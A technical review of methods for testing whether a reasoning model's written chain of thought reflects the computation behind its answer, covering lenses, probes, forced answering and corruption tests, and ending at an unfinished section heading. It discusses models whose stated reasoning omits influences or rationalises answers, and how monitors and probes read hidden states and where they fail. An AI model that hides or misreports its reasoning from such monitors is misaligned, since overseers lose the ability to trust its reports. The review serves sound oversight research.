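# Checking whether a model's reasoning is faithful to its answer, with probes and LLM judges

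## What faithfulness means and what can be measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write at length before it answers. This text is called the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, and it tends to read like a person working through a problem on paper, trying options and correcting mistakes. Faithfulness is the degree to which the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers check it by examining the numbers the model computes while it writes, or by studying the text and observing how the answer changes when someone edits it. The two approaches can give different results for the same reasoning.

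People who oversee models and researchers who study them already rely on the models' written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes monitors, automated systems that read this reasoning and flag suspicious behaviour so that someone can block or review it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of them, a method or safety argument depended on the assumption that the written reasoning reports the model's computation. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, the share was 40%.

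### How a reasoning model produces text

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token, it turns every token so far into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a series of layers. Each layer updates each token's vector, partly using the vectors of earlier tokens. The vector at one token and one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden states form a grid, with tokens along one axis and layers along the other. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) writes a hidden state as h with two indices, one for the layer and one for the generation step.

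After its last layer, the model converts the newest hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one token, appends it to the text and runs through its layers again. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes this step as a collapse of a rich vector into a single token, which the model must then re-read as ordinary text before it can act on it.

The rest of what the vector encoded does not appear in the text, but the model can still use it. At any later token, each layer can draw on what the layer below it computed at earlier tokens. Information can therefore pass between tokens without being written down, but it moves up a layer each time and eventually reaches the last one. The model can only return a late layer's result to the first layer by writing a token. Korbak and colleagues base their case for monitoring on this limit, which means that a long enough chain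 of steps, each depending on the one before, has to pass through the text somewhere.

Nothing in a language model's architecture ensures that its written reasoning describes the computation that produced it. Barez and colleagues point out that the network works along several routes at once, while a written explanation can follow only one. They cite a study by Lindsey and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined something like a lookup table for sums of about that size with separate machinery for addition. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

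Training does little to make reasoning faithful. Developers mostly reward reasoning models for the final answer, so training shapes the reasoning mainly by how much it helps produce that answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that Pavel Izmailov, who worked on Anthropic's first reasoning model, doubts this kind of training gives models an incentive to write faithful reasoning.

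### Three questions under one name

The term "faithfulness" is older than reasoning models, and researchers have never quite agreed on what it means. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that a yes-or-no standard may be unrealistic and called for a graded one. Barez and colleagues set four conditions. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the reasoning, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound by the standards of its field. The soundness condition fits badly because a model can reason wrongly and still report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this but still call the four conditions jointly necessary.

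It also answers the objection that people rationalise too and nobody demands this much of them. One reason to demand more of models is that investigators can check a person's testimony against documents, while users of written reasoning often don't check it against anything. Another is that researchers may examine a model's internals in ways that law and morality forbid with a person.

No single experiment tests all of this. Most studies measure something narrower, and the narrower things differ.

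Researchers test three properties of reasoning text. The first is mention, or whether the text mentions what influenced the answer. Testing this requires an influence whose effect is known, so researchers usually plant a hint in the prompt and look for it in the text. The second is dependence, or whether the answer depends on the text. Researchers test this by cutting or altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) splits dependence into whether the model needs its text and whether text that contains an error constrains what follows. The third is timing, or whether the text shows when the answer was formed. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by checking, at each reasoning step, whether the model's hidden states already give the correct answer a probability above 0.3 and whether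 that answer has appeared in the text. This is a stand-in for comparing answer commitment, the point after which the model's own preferred answer stops changing, with answer arrival, the point at which the answer first appears in the text. Performative reasoning is text that continues to deliberate after commitment.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. A researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: (A) Earth, (B) Mars, (C) Jupiter or (D) Saturn. The model correctly picks C. The researcher then adds "My teacher thinks it's D" to the prompt, and the model switches to D. In its written reasoning, the model notes the teacher's suggestion, rules out A and B because the gas giants spin faster, gives Jupiter's day as ten hours and Saturn's as a little over nine, and concludes D.

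This trace passes on mention because its opening sentence refers to the teacher. When the researcher cuts the text after that sentence and makes the model answer immediately, it answers D. She then restores the text, corrects the length of Saturn's day to ten and a half hours and lets the model finish, and it still answers D. The planetary facts did not affect the answer, so the trace fails on dependence. It also seems to fail on timing, since the model would have answered D after the first sentence, but the text doesn't reach D until the last.

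Suppose instead that the trace never mentions the teacher but contains the same false figure for Saturn. The model answers C if the researcher cuts the text just before that figure and D if she cuts it just after. If she corrects the figure, the answer returns to C. This trace fails on mention but passes on dependence and timing, because the hint changed the answer by changing the figure. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found that hints can change a real model's answer through the text even when the text never names them. They call such omissions incompleteness rather than unfaithfulness. That seems fair as a matter of definition, but someone reading the second trace to find out why the model got the planet wrong would never learn about the teacher.

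Even a check for whether the reasoning mentions a hint can be loose or strict. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) discusses a trace in which the model notes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. A keyword search counts this trace as faithful because it mentions the professor, but an LLM judge (a language model that labels another model's reasoning) counts it as unfaithful because it presents the chemistry as the reason for the answer. Young calls the judge's stricter standard "dependence", which can be confusing because the judge only reads the text and does not test whether changing it would change the answer.

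### Latent and behavioural evidence

Latent evidence comes from a model's hidden states. Researchers usually collect it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from those states. Behavioural evidence comes from the model's outputs. Researchers can collect it by reading the model's reasoning, as LLM judges do, or by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

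Researchers can assess mention with behavioural evidence, at least once they know what the influence was. The same is mostly true of dependence. Latent evidence is most useful for assessing timing, because timing concerns what the model has settled before it appears in the text.

A probe may find information in a hidden state even if the model never uses that information. A reader of the text can fail in the ways *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists for monitors. The text may lack the relevant information or present it in a form nobody can follow, or the reader may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text.

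The planet example used forced answering to find when the model reached its answer, which means cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once. Many studies use this method, and many treat the result as a view of the model's internal belief. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), for instance, groups forced answers with probes as predictions "based on the model's internals". But its forced answers measure an output, the probability the model gives to each answer letter after the researchers have cut its text and inserted their own prompt. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) takes almost the same measurement, the probabilities over answer letters just before the model emits one, and calls it behavioural.

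The label matters because interrupting the model changes its input. The model still does some computation between the interruption and its answer, and Boppana and colleagues note that it can use this computation to combine information from the earlier text. A forced answer of D could therefore mean that the model had already settled on D, or that it worked out D only when prompted to answer. Boppana and colleagues also suggest that forced answers may do worse than probes in smaller models because the inserted prompt is not text the model would have written itself.

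Other studies draw even stronger conclusions from the method. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) scores reasoning as faithful if the model answers differently without it, and as unfaithful otherwise. This rule counts a model as unfaithful if it gets an easy question right both with and without reasoning, however accurate its reasoning text is. The paper does warn that asking for the answer alone may make the model process the question differently.

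In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model's forced answer matched its most common freely reasoned answer on only 67% of test questions, and on 56% of the most recent set. The paper calls the forced answer a "near-exact proxy" for the model's committed answer, but on the questions where the answers didn't match, the forced answer is at best a record of where the model started.

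The word "latent" can mislead. Li, Krishnan and Padman use "latent correctness" for whether the written reasoning reaches the right answer, regardless of the answer the model then gives. In one of their cases, a model faces a question about where tonsillar tissue lies, and the user asks, "Are you sure?" The written reasoning works its way back to the correct option, C, but the model then answers D. Even when the written reasoning reaches a clear conclusion, the model may not give that conclusion as its answer. In this report's terms, all of this evidence is behavioural because it comes from the model's outputs.

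### Where the reasoning happens

Researchers also have a larger disagreement about what they should be measuring. Wang's position paper, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), sets out three hypotheses. Under H1, reasoning takes place in the model's hidden states. The model forms its intermediate commitments along a path through those states, and the text gives only partial access to them. Under H2, reasoning takes place in the text. Under H0, the null hypothesis, neither matters much as such, and models do better because they get more computation of any kind, whether they use it for words, search or repeated attempts.

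The hypotheses predict different things. If H2 is right, changing the content of the text should move the answer more than any other intervention. If H0 is right, an equal amount of extra computation without meaningful text should produce most of the same gains. If H1 is right, commitments should often form in the hidden states before they appear in the text, and changing those states should change the reasoning even where the text is missing or misleading.

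Wang argues that H1 is the best default. Written reasoning improves answers, but this doesn't settle the question, because a model that writes more also computes more. One very good piece of evidence for H0 is that researchers at New York University replaced the reasoning steps with meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, and kept much of the benefit on some tasks. H0 doesn't explain why particular hidden states predict a correct answer before the written reasoning reaches it, or why adjusting a few internal features can improve reasoning without any written steps. H1 is consistent with both findings. Wang treats a probe result without a causal follow-up as merely suggestive.

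The paper then tests the hypotheses against each other on three open models, comparing methods that work through text, hidden states and extra computation, using matched amounts of compute. On GSM8K-Platinum, a set of school-level word problems, the hidden-state methods led by 1.9 percentage points. On HotpotQA, where the set-up made success depend on a written retrieval plan, the text methods led by 2.3. Extra computation led by 3.4 on harder mathematics problems where a verifier ranked candidate solutions, and no method clearly led on a programming test. In a more direct comparison on the word problems, keeping the relevant hidden states and corrupting the text scored 4.9 points higher than keeping the text and removing the hidden states. On HotpotQA, keeping the text scored higher.

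These results support H1 less strongly than the title suggests. Wang assigned each task to a regime beforehand, and each hypothesis was better supported in the regime built to suit it. The "ordinary" regime, where H1 is better supported, is defined as one where nothing makes the written text essential to success. Whether H1 should be the default therefore depends on how much of what reasoning models do is ordinary in this sense, and four benchmarks are not enough to determine that.

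School-level word problems need few steps, so a model can do much of the work without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues argue that on long and difficult tasks, the architecture forces the model to put reasoning into the text. The most severe risks probably involve tasks of that kind, though they leave this open. Wang allows for such cases as local exceptions, but someone who cares mainly about hard tasks could just as reasonably call them the rule.

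It is also odd to treat text and hidden states as rivals, because hidden states produce every token, and a token affects the answer only through the hidden states that form when the model re-reads it. Damaging those states will hurt performance whether the reasoning is in the text or in the hidden states. Wang tries to avoid this problem by comparing the two directly, but the comparison is between corrupting a text and removing part of a vector, and no common unit shows that the two changes are equally severe.

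Researchers still disagree sharply about how to interpret a model's reasoning text. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University compares the text to mumbling that jogs the memory, where the words barely matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would".

Written reasoning can be faithful even if H1 is right, because a process that runs entirely in hidden states can still be reported accurately, just as a person can describe a decision they didn't make in words. If H2 is right, the text may still leave out some of the influences on it. In the second planet trace, the reasoning took place in the text, but the text didn't mention the teacher. Mention, dependence and timing therefore have to be tested in each trace, whichever hypothesis is right.

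## Reading the coming answer from hidden states

To find out when a model settled on its answer, researchers have to extract information about that answer from the model's hidden states. Some methods pass a hidden state through the model's own output layers and look at which tokens come out. Others train a probe on hidden states from many traces.

### Borrowing the model's own vocabulary

To get token probabilities from its last hidden state, a model rescales it, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token, and passes the resulting scores through a function called softmax. The logit lens does the same with a hidden state from an earlier layer:

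$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, norm is the rescaling and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The lens needs no training. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the lens's output as what the model would predict if it had to stop at that layer. Early layers often give tokens with no apparent connection to the text, and later layers may replace a token that ranks first at layer 10.

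Li and colleagues apply the lens at the end of each reasoning step, at every second layer, and record the probability of the correct answer's token. But the unembedding matrix is meant to predict the next token, which after a reasoning step is usually something like "So" or "Next". At the last layer, the lens reproduces the model's output, so a high probability for the answer there means the model is about to write it.

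In an example from Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that an expression is at least 16. The lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00 at that step and 1.00 at the next, where the model wrote that the minimum value is 16. Li and colleagues concede that in derivations like this the lens may track the answer token rather than the model's knowledge of the solution. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes an extension that predicts further ahead, using a learned linear map from a hidden state to the one the model will have several tokens later.

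The middle layers don't encode information in quite the same form as the last layer, whose output the unembedding matrix is trained to decode. The tuned lens corrects for this by replacing $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ before unembedding. Researchers fit $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ for each layer so that the lens's probabilities are as close as possible to those of the last layer. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) used about 65 million tokens of general text to fit them.

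The correction can make a computation readable several layers earlier. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traced how a model gets from "best" to "worst" in a completion about the best of times. The logit lens made the relevant machinery legible only at layers 9 to 11, while the tuned lens showed it from layer 3. But *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) points out that training a lens to reproduce the last layer biases it towards the model's eventual output. Such a lens may therefore miss intermediate values that the model computes but never writes.

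Patchscopes also uses the model itself to read a hidden state, but has it generate text. The researcher copies a hidden state from the trace into a separate prompt designed to make the model put the state's content into words. The prompt might repeat a few words and leave the last repetition for the model to complete. The readout is whatever the model writes next. Patchscopes needs no training, and because the remaining layers process the state again, it can reveal content that one matrix multiplication misses. As with forced answering, however, some of the output may come from computation that the new prompt set off.

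### Training a classifier instead

A linear probe predicts the answer from a hidden state without using the model's vocabulary. It scores each possible answer by taking the dot product of the hidden state and a vector learned for that answer, then picks the answer with the highest score. To train the probe, researchers collect hidden states from many traces and label each state with the answer the probe should predict.

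*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) builds a simple probe of this kind for yes-or-no questions. It takes the hidden state at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", before the model has written any reasoning. It averages these states over the questions the model goes on to answer "yes", does the same for "no", and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new question by how closely its hidden state points that way.

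The colon is an obvious place to look. In the middle of a trace thousands of tokens long, nobody knows in advance which token to use. The attention probe learns to choose. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) explains it in terms of two scores for each token: a query score, which sets how much the token counts, and a value score, which is what the token contributes. Boppana and colleagues use a probe of this type to predict which of four options the model will finally choose. At token $t$ it computes

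$$\alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q^\top h_i)}{\sum_{j\le t}\exp(q^\top h_j)},\qquad p_t=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{i\le t}\alpha_i V h_i\Big)$$

The vector $q$ and the matrix $V$ are the learned parts, and $V$ has one row for each option. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one, and $p_t$ gives the probabilities of A, B, C and D based on everything up to token $t$.

Boppana and colleagues train the probe on traces cut off at random points, each labelled with the model's eventual answer. A probe trained only on complete traces could learn to find where the model states its answer near the end, and would then be useless before that point. Including traces cut off early forces the probe to use whatever information is available by then. At test time, the researchers run the probe at every position.

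On DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, the best attention probe averaged 87.98% accuracy over all positions. The best linear probe, which read one token at a time, had an accuracy of 31.85%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Boppana and colleagues also trained an attention probe on random labels. It scored 28.24%, and they concluded that the real probe reads out information rather than working out the answer itself. This control is weaker than it looks, because a probe trained on random labels will fail on new questions however powerful it is. The probe's small size supports their conclusion better, because five learned vectors leave little capacity for answering general-knowledge questions.

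### Where the answer sits in a long trace

Boppana and colleagues infer from the linear probe's failure that the model updates its answer at particular tokens instead of keeping it available at every token. That may be right, but the linear probe could instead have failed because they reused training settings chosen to suit the attention probe. These settings matter a lot, since the attention probe scored about 25.5% when its learning rate was one hundred times lower.

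In other experiments, probes have predicted the answer from single tokens better than chance. Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, studied models that reason about which of four directions to move on a grid. Linear probes on randomly chosen tokens predicted the move with 65.5% accuracy in GPT-OSS-20B and 34.7% in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where chance is 25%. The task was easier in one respect, because these probes predicted the move the model would make if stopped at that token, while those of Boppana and colleagues had to predict the answer at the end of the trace from every token.

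The choice of token mattered more than the choice of layer. Dimofte and colleagues ranked tokens by the probability that the Jacobian lens gave to words about direction. This lens is a relative of the logit lens that first multiplies a hidden state by the average effect that small changes at its layer have on the last layer. On tokens where this probability was high, the GPT-OSS-20B probe trained on random tokens reached 75.1% accuracy. Accuracy still rose with the probability after they removed every direction word and the two tokens on either side of it.

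In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) found an even more uneven pattern on synthetic logic puzzles, where chance accuracy is about 18%. Their single-token probe predicted Qwen3.5-4B's answer 18% of the time at sixteen tokens before the model first wrote it in the conclusion, 39% at four tokens before, and 86% at one token before. Two tokens after the answer, accuracy fell back to 39%.

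The answer seems easy to read at some tokens and hard or impossible at others. An attention probe still works well because it needs only a few informative tokens somewhere in the prefix, and it can keep using them for the rest of the trace. A confident reading at token 5,000 therefore shows that the first 5,000 hidden states contain enough to predict the answer, but the useful ones may be much earlier. In both large models Boppana and colleagues tested, some probes already predicted the answer better than chance from the question's tokens.

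Combining information from many tokens probably matters more than learning which tokens to combine. In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's response would be harmful. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. The mean AUROC was 72.0% for probes on the last token, 91.3% for probes that averaged over tokens, and 92.5% for probes that took the maximum. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a learned attention probe did worse than a linear probe on plain averages, especially on long texts, and had trouble learning which tokens to focus on when one label was rare.

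Results from Chrabąszcz and colleagues suggest that the need for pooling, as this combining is known, depends on the training data, although they call it necessary. For Qwen3-14B, taking the maximum beat using the last token by 21 points when they trained on labelled texts pasted into a template, but the gap was under four points when they trained on the model's own reasoning and responses.

### From single readings to a trajectory

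A token-level probe makes a prediction at every token, and the resulting trajectory shows how the prediction changes as the model writes. In one trace from Boppana and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 is working out what a line of Python prints. The probe predicts option B, with confidence rising to 90%, until the model writes at step 38 that the question concerns Python 3. The probe's prediction then changes along with the text.

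The shape of the curve depends partly on how the probe combines tokens. Chrabąszcz and colleagues found that last-token readings, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, which makes any single reading nearly useless. Averages have the opposite problem, because after 5,000 tokens, one more can hardly change the average.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues prefer a running maximum. Their probe converts each hidden state into a shorter list of features and keeps each feature's highest value so far. The overall score can still fall, because some features count against the prediction. But an idea that the model raised and then dropped will continue to affect the score, because no feature's value ever goes back down. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) avoids this by pooling over only the most recent sentences, on the grounds that pooling over the whole prefix mixes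 early and late reasoning. If answer commitment is dated by when a curve crosses a threshold, these methods are likely to give different dates.

The shape of a trajectory may be informative. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a second classifier on features such as slope, volatility and final level. In the 34 harmfulness tests where the original probe scored below 70%, this classifier scored 21.7 points higher on average. Some of that gain has little to do with shape, because the second classifier learned from what the model actually did, while the original probe learned from template labels. On one dataset, the original probe for Gemma-4-12B scored 30.7%, so it ranked most pairs the wrong way round, and reversing its scores would have given 69.3%.

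### Layers, labels and targets

Boppana and colleagues train a separate probe for each layer and report the best one. In DeepSeek-R1, probes at about layers 20 to 60 could predict the answer. Choosing the best probe by its test accuracy slightly overstates how well it works, though the effect is probably small when so many layers do well. Interpreting failed probes is a bigger concern. In a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, probes failed at most layers, and Boppana and colleagues suspect unstable training. Han and colleagues had a similar failure and warn that it doesn't show the information is absent.

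The choice of layer matters more for the logit lens. Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B in 14 configurations. In 12 of them, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers, so the lens showed little of the answer halfway through the network.

A template probe is trained on texts that people have already labelled, so it learns to recognise harmful content rather than to predict whether the model will produce it. Such probes still predicted harmful output well, but the same approach worked poorly in mathematics. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes to recognise solutions containing errors, then used them to predict whether a model's own answer would be wrong. The probes scored between 66% and 76% on competition problems, and between 31% and 76% on school-level ones.

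The choice of training questions has a similar effect. Boppana and colleagues trained probes on MMLU-Redux and applied them to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The probes' average accuracy for DeepSeek-R1 fell to 67.8%. The model may settle on its answers later when questions are hard, or the probes may transfer badly. To check, they trained the probe further on 19 of the new questions and saw almost no change. But they used the learning rate at which their probes had learned nothing on MMLU-Redux, so the check can't rule out poor transfer.

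The most important choice is what to predict. In the planet question, the right answer is C and a hint leads the model to D. A method that tracks the correct answer, like the logit lens in Li and colleagues, would measure C, so it could show no commitment to any answer even if the model had settled on D from the first sentence. A probe for the model's own answer, like that of Boppana and colleagues, should find D. A probe for whether the model will be right should give a low score, but that score wouldn't show which wrong answer is coming.

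Han and colleagues compared two further targets at the same token. They used traces in which the model mentions a wrong candidate before it first names its answer, and probed the token just before that mention. In Qwen3.5-4B, a probe trained to predict the candidate about to appear was right 96.6% of the time. A probe of the same design, trained to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, where chance was 18.6%. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on which target the probe was trained to predict. Whether a readable answer means the model has made a decision is a separate question.

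### When two readers agree

Li and colleagues checked their logit lens against two other methods of reading hidden states, Patchscopes and a tuned lens. On 8,864 reasoning steps from three models and seven benchmarks, the logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on whether the model had committed to the correct answer in 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at the last layers. The tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2% of steps in each of four model-benchmark combinations.

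At middle layers, Patchscopes found a commitment that the logit lens missed on 24.4% of steps, and the reverse essentially never happened. Li and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative, so any commitment it indicates is probably real. However, a lens that never indicated a commitment would produce the same one-sided disagreement, and the logit lens may come close to that at middle layers.

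They also conclude that their alignment scores are lower bounds, which doesn't follow. The score is the share of steps on which the lens and the text agree about whether the answer is present. If the lens misses a commitment after the text has stated the answer, the score is too low. But if it misses one before the text states the answer, the score is too high, because a real mismatch, which is what the study set out to find, counts as a match.

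The 99% agreement with the tuned lens is even weaker evidence, because the two lenses are nearly the same. Both end with the same unembedding matrix, so if that matrix or the chosen answer token poorly reflects what the model has computed, both will be wrong. The tuned lens can also start out identical to the logit lens, as in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which sets the tuned lens's correction to zero before training. Li and colleagues fitted theirs on 30 examples, while a full correction in Qwen2.5-7B has nearly 13 million weights per layer. If their correction also started at zero, training may hardly have changed it.

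The figure is also a raw percentage. If each lens reported a commitment on 5% of steps, any two lenses would agree on at least 90% of steps, even if they never picked the same one. Cohen's kappa for each pair of readers would have been more informative because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Different methods of reading the same hidden states can give very different results. At layer 15 of GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe predicted the model's next move with 80.0% accuracy on the tokens that Dimofte and colleagues had selected. When they used the Jacobian lens as the predictor, taking whichever of the four moves it rated highest, accuracy at that layer was 26.6%, barely above chance. The hidden states contained information about the next move, but not in a form that matched the model's words for the moves. *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers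 in Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that a low logit-lens score doesn't mean a probe would fail, and that a high score means more than a successful probe because probes succeed too easily.

### Answers that don't fit in a token

A lens gives probabilities for single tokens, but many answers are several tokens long. Researchers commonly score a long answer by its first token, which works unless two candidates start with the same one. For example, if the tokenizer splits numbers into groups of three digits, 125400 and 125900 both start with the token 125, so they get the same score.

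*Silent Dissent* (2026) tests whether models that give in to a majority still represent their original premise. It handles names carefully. It looks up the first token of each substantial word, discards tokens that two candidates share, and drops a case from the statistics for any candidate left without a token. Candidates with similar names are therefore the most likely to be excluded.

The answers in ProsQA, one of the benchmarks Li and colleagues used, are invented words such as "wumpus" and "impus". When they removed the answer token's direction from the hidden states in one trace, the model began writing "wumpu" and "impu". Removing one token's direction affected both words, which suggests that the lens was scoring a fragment shared by several possible answers.

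Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because every answer is a single letter, which is partly why Boppana and colleagues chose their benchmarks. But the method then reads only a letter from the hidden states. In one physics question, the logit lens gave the correct option, B, a probability of at least 0.89 through all 15 steps, while Llama 3.1 8B calculated a speed that matched none of the options. Li and colleagues take this to mean that the model knew the answer all along, but it could also have favoured the letter B for reasons unrelated to the physics.

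Fixed thresholds can also fail. Li and colleagues sort mismatches between lens and text into five overlapping categories. A mismatch counts as a "confabulated step" if the answer's probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next, while other categories require a large jump or high confidence. In Gemma 3 27B, all 5,880 mismatches counted as confabulated steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to soft-capping, a function that squeezes large output scores towards a ceiling. This compresses the probabilities, so the jumps never reach the thresholds for the other categories.

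That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. Gemma 3 12B, from the same family, produced a normal spread of categories under the same thresholds, and Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. Leaving out the 27B model lowers the overall share of confabulated steps only from 58.0% to 56.5%. The failure is still worrying because a lens that responds too weakly makes the probability look flat, and the framework counts a flat probability as evidence that the model's answer was already settled. The fault was obvious in Gemma 3 27B because it affected every mismatch, but a milder version in another model would look like a real result.

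## Cutting short and corrupting the written reasoning

To test whether the written reasoning affects the answer, researchers cut the reasoning short or plant an error in it. Probes and lenses can't show this effect.

### Early answering and added mistakes

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) described both kinds of test before the first reasoning models appeared. Their 175-billion-parameter assistant wrote about four sentences of reasoning per question. In the first test, called early answering, they made the assistant answer after each sentence and counted how often that answer matched the one it gave after the full reasoning. In the second, another model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the assistant continued the reasoning from there.

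How often the reasoning changed the answer varied widely between tasks, from more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, to less than 10% on three sets of school science questions. How much the answers depended on the reasoning had little to do with whether it improved accuracy. On logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than they did in any other task except AQuA.

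In one example from Lanham and colleagues, the answer follows the text only loosely. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%, which is option D. The planted mistake changes 24% to 20%, so the model calculates 6% and picks option C, 4.67%. Lanham and colleagues say the model often chooses the option closest to its result, but here 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. The test counts this as dependence because the answer changed, even though the corrupted text supports none of the options. They presented neither test as conclusive evidence of faithfulness.

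### The commitment boundary

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* applies early answering to reasoning models. For a trace of n sentences, the researchers build n+1 prefixes, from no reasoning at all to the complete text. After each prefix they add the marker that ends the model's thinking and the words "Therefore, the final answer is", and the model answers. They record the answer and p_i, the model's confidence after i sentences, which they take from the probability of the answer's first token. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

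$$\Delta_i=p_i-p_{i-1},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_{1\le i\le n}\Delta_i$$

The researchers then sort every step using a threshold halfway between p_0 and p_n. A step below the threshold is a no-guess. A step above it is a mid-guess if the model's answer at that step differs from its final answer, and a final-guess if the two match.

The paper's main text defines p_i as the highest probability of any next token, but an appendix defines it as the probability of the final answer's first token. Suppose a model working on the planet question becomes confident in Jupiter and later switches to Saturn. Under the main text's definition, p_i is high before and after the switch, so the largest rise could occur at the sentence that introduced Jupiter, even though Jupiter isn't the final answer.

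In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. This is better evidence of a real boundary than the mere presence of a largest rise, which every trace has. The boundary's position depended mostly on the model family. Depending on the dataset, it came after 13–23% of the reasoning tokens in Gemma 4 26B and after 43–68% in GPT-OSS-20B. Sentences began with words like "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it.

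The researchers call the sentences after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it. They tested this on GPT-OSS-20B with problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, by shifting randomly chosen numbers in the text by up to 5. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they corrupted 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they corrupted 20% of those after it. At 50% corruption, the figures were 27% and 72%.

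The two conditions differ in more than which part was corrupted. When the researchers corrupted the later text, they kept an intact prefix that was enough to produce the answer. When they corrupted the prefix, they deleted everything after it, so the model had no later text to help it recover. A fairer test would corrupt the prefix and keep the rest.

The 72% figure also fits badly with calling the later text "epiphenomenal". If that text had no influence, corrupting it would never change the answer, but corruption at 50% changed the answer in 28% of runs. The model may have copied a corrupted restatement of its answer or followed a check that now seemed to fail, but in either case it was using the text. A check that finds no mistake doesn't change the answer, so truncation can't distinguish a check written for show from one that would have changed the answer if it had found an error.

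The result also depends on which traces the researchers kept. They dropped traces in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning. The answer was available before the first sentence of those traces, so the average commitment point over all traces would probably be earlier. They also dropped traces in which reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. Every remaining trace therefore includes a substantial rise in confidence, and this filter should remove most cases where the model reasoned to a wrong answer.

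A third filter removed traces in which a forced answer differed from the final one but began with the same token, so every trace it removed was one in which the forced answer changed. For Gemma on AIME, it removed 51 of 90 traces. The boundary therefore describes traces in which reasoning helped and any tentative answers were easy to tell apart. The filters also left a different set of questions for each model, which may explain part of the gap between families.

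Locating the boundary takes a separate run of the model for every sentence. To avoid this, the researchers trained an attention probe to predict the three stages from hidden states, and stopped the reasoning once the probe had predicted final-guess for a set number of sentences in a row. On MATH-500, stopping GPT-OSS-20B at the first final-guess prediction kept 89% of its full accuracy and saved 39% of the tokens. Waiting for five in a row kept 98% and saved 26%. Cutting every trace at a fixed percentage did worse.

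The probe is better at detecting that the answer has settled than at locating when it settled. Its detection rate on MATH-500 was 92% for GPT-OSS-20B and 98% for Qwen3-14B, but it fired exactly at the boundary in only 27% and 4% of traces. In the detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B, detections and early firings add up to 100%, so the detection rate seems to count any firing that isn't early, no matter how long after the boundary it comes. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, early stopping saved 6% of the tokens but lowered accuracy from 97% to 86%, which would be surprising if the skipped text had no effect on the answer. The probe's training labels also came from forced answers, so it inherits their errors.

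### Comparing two answers at every token

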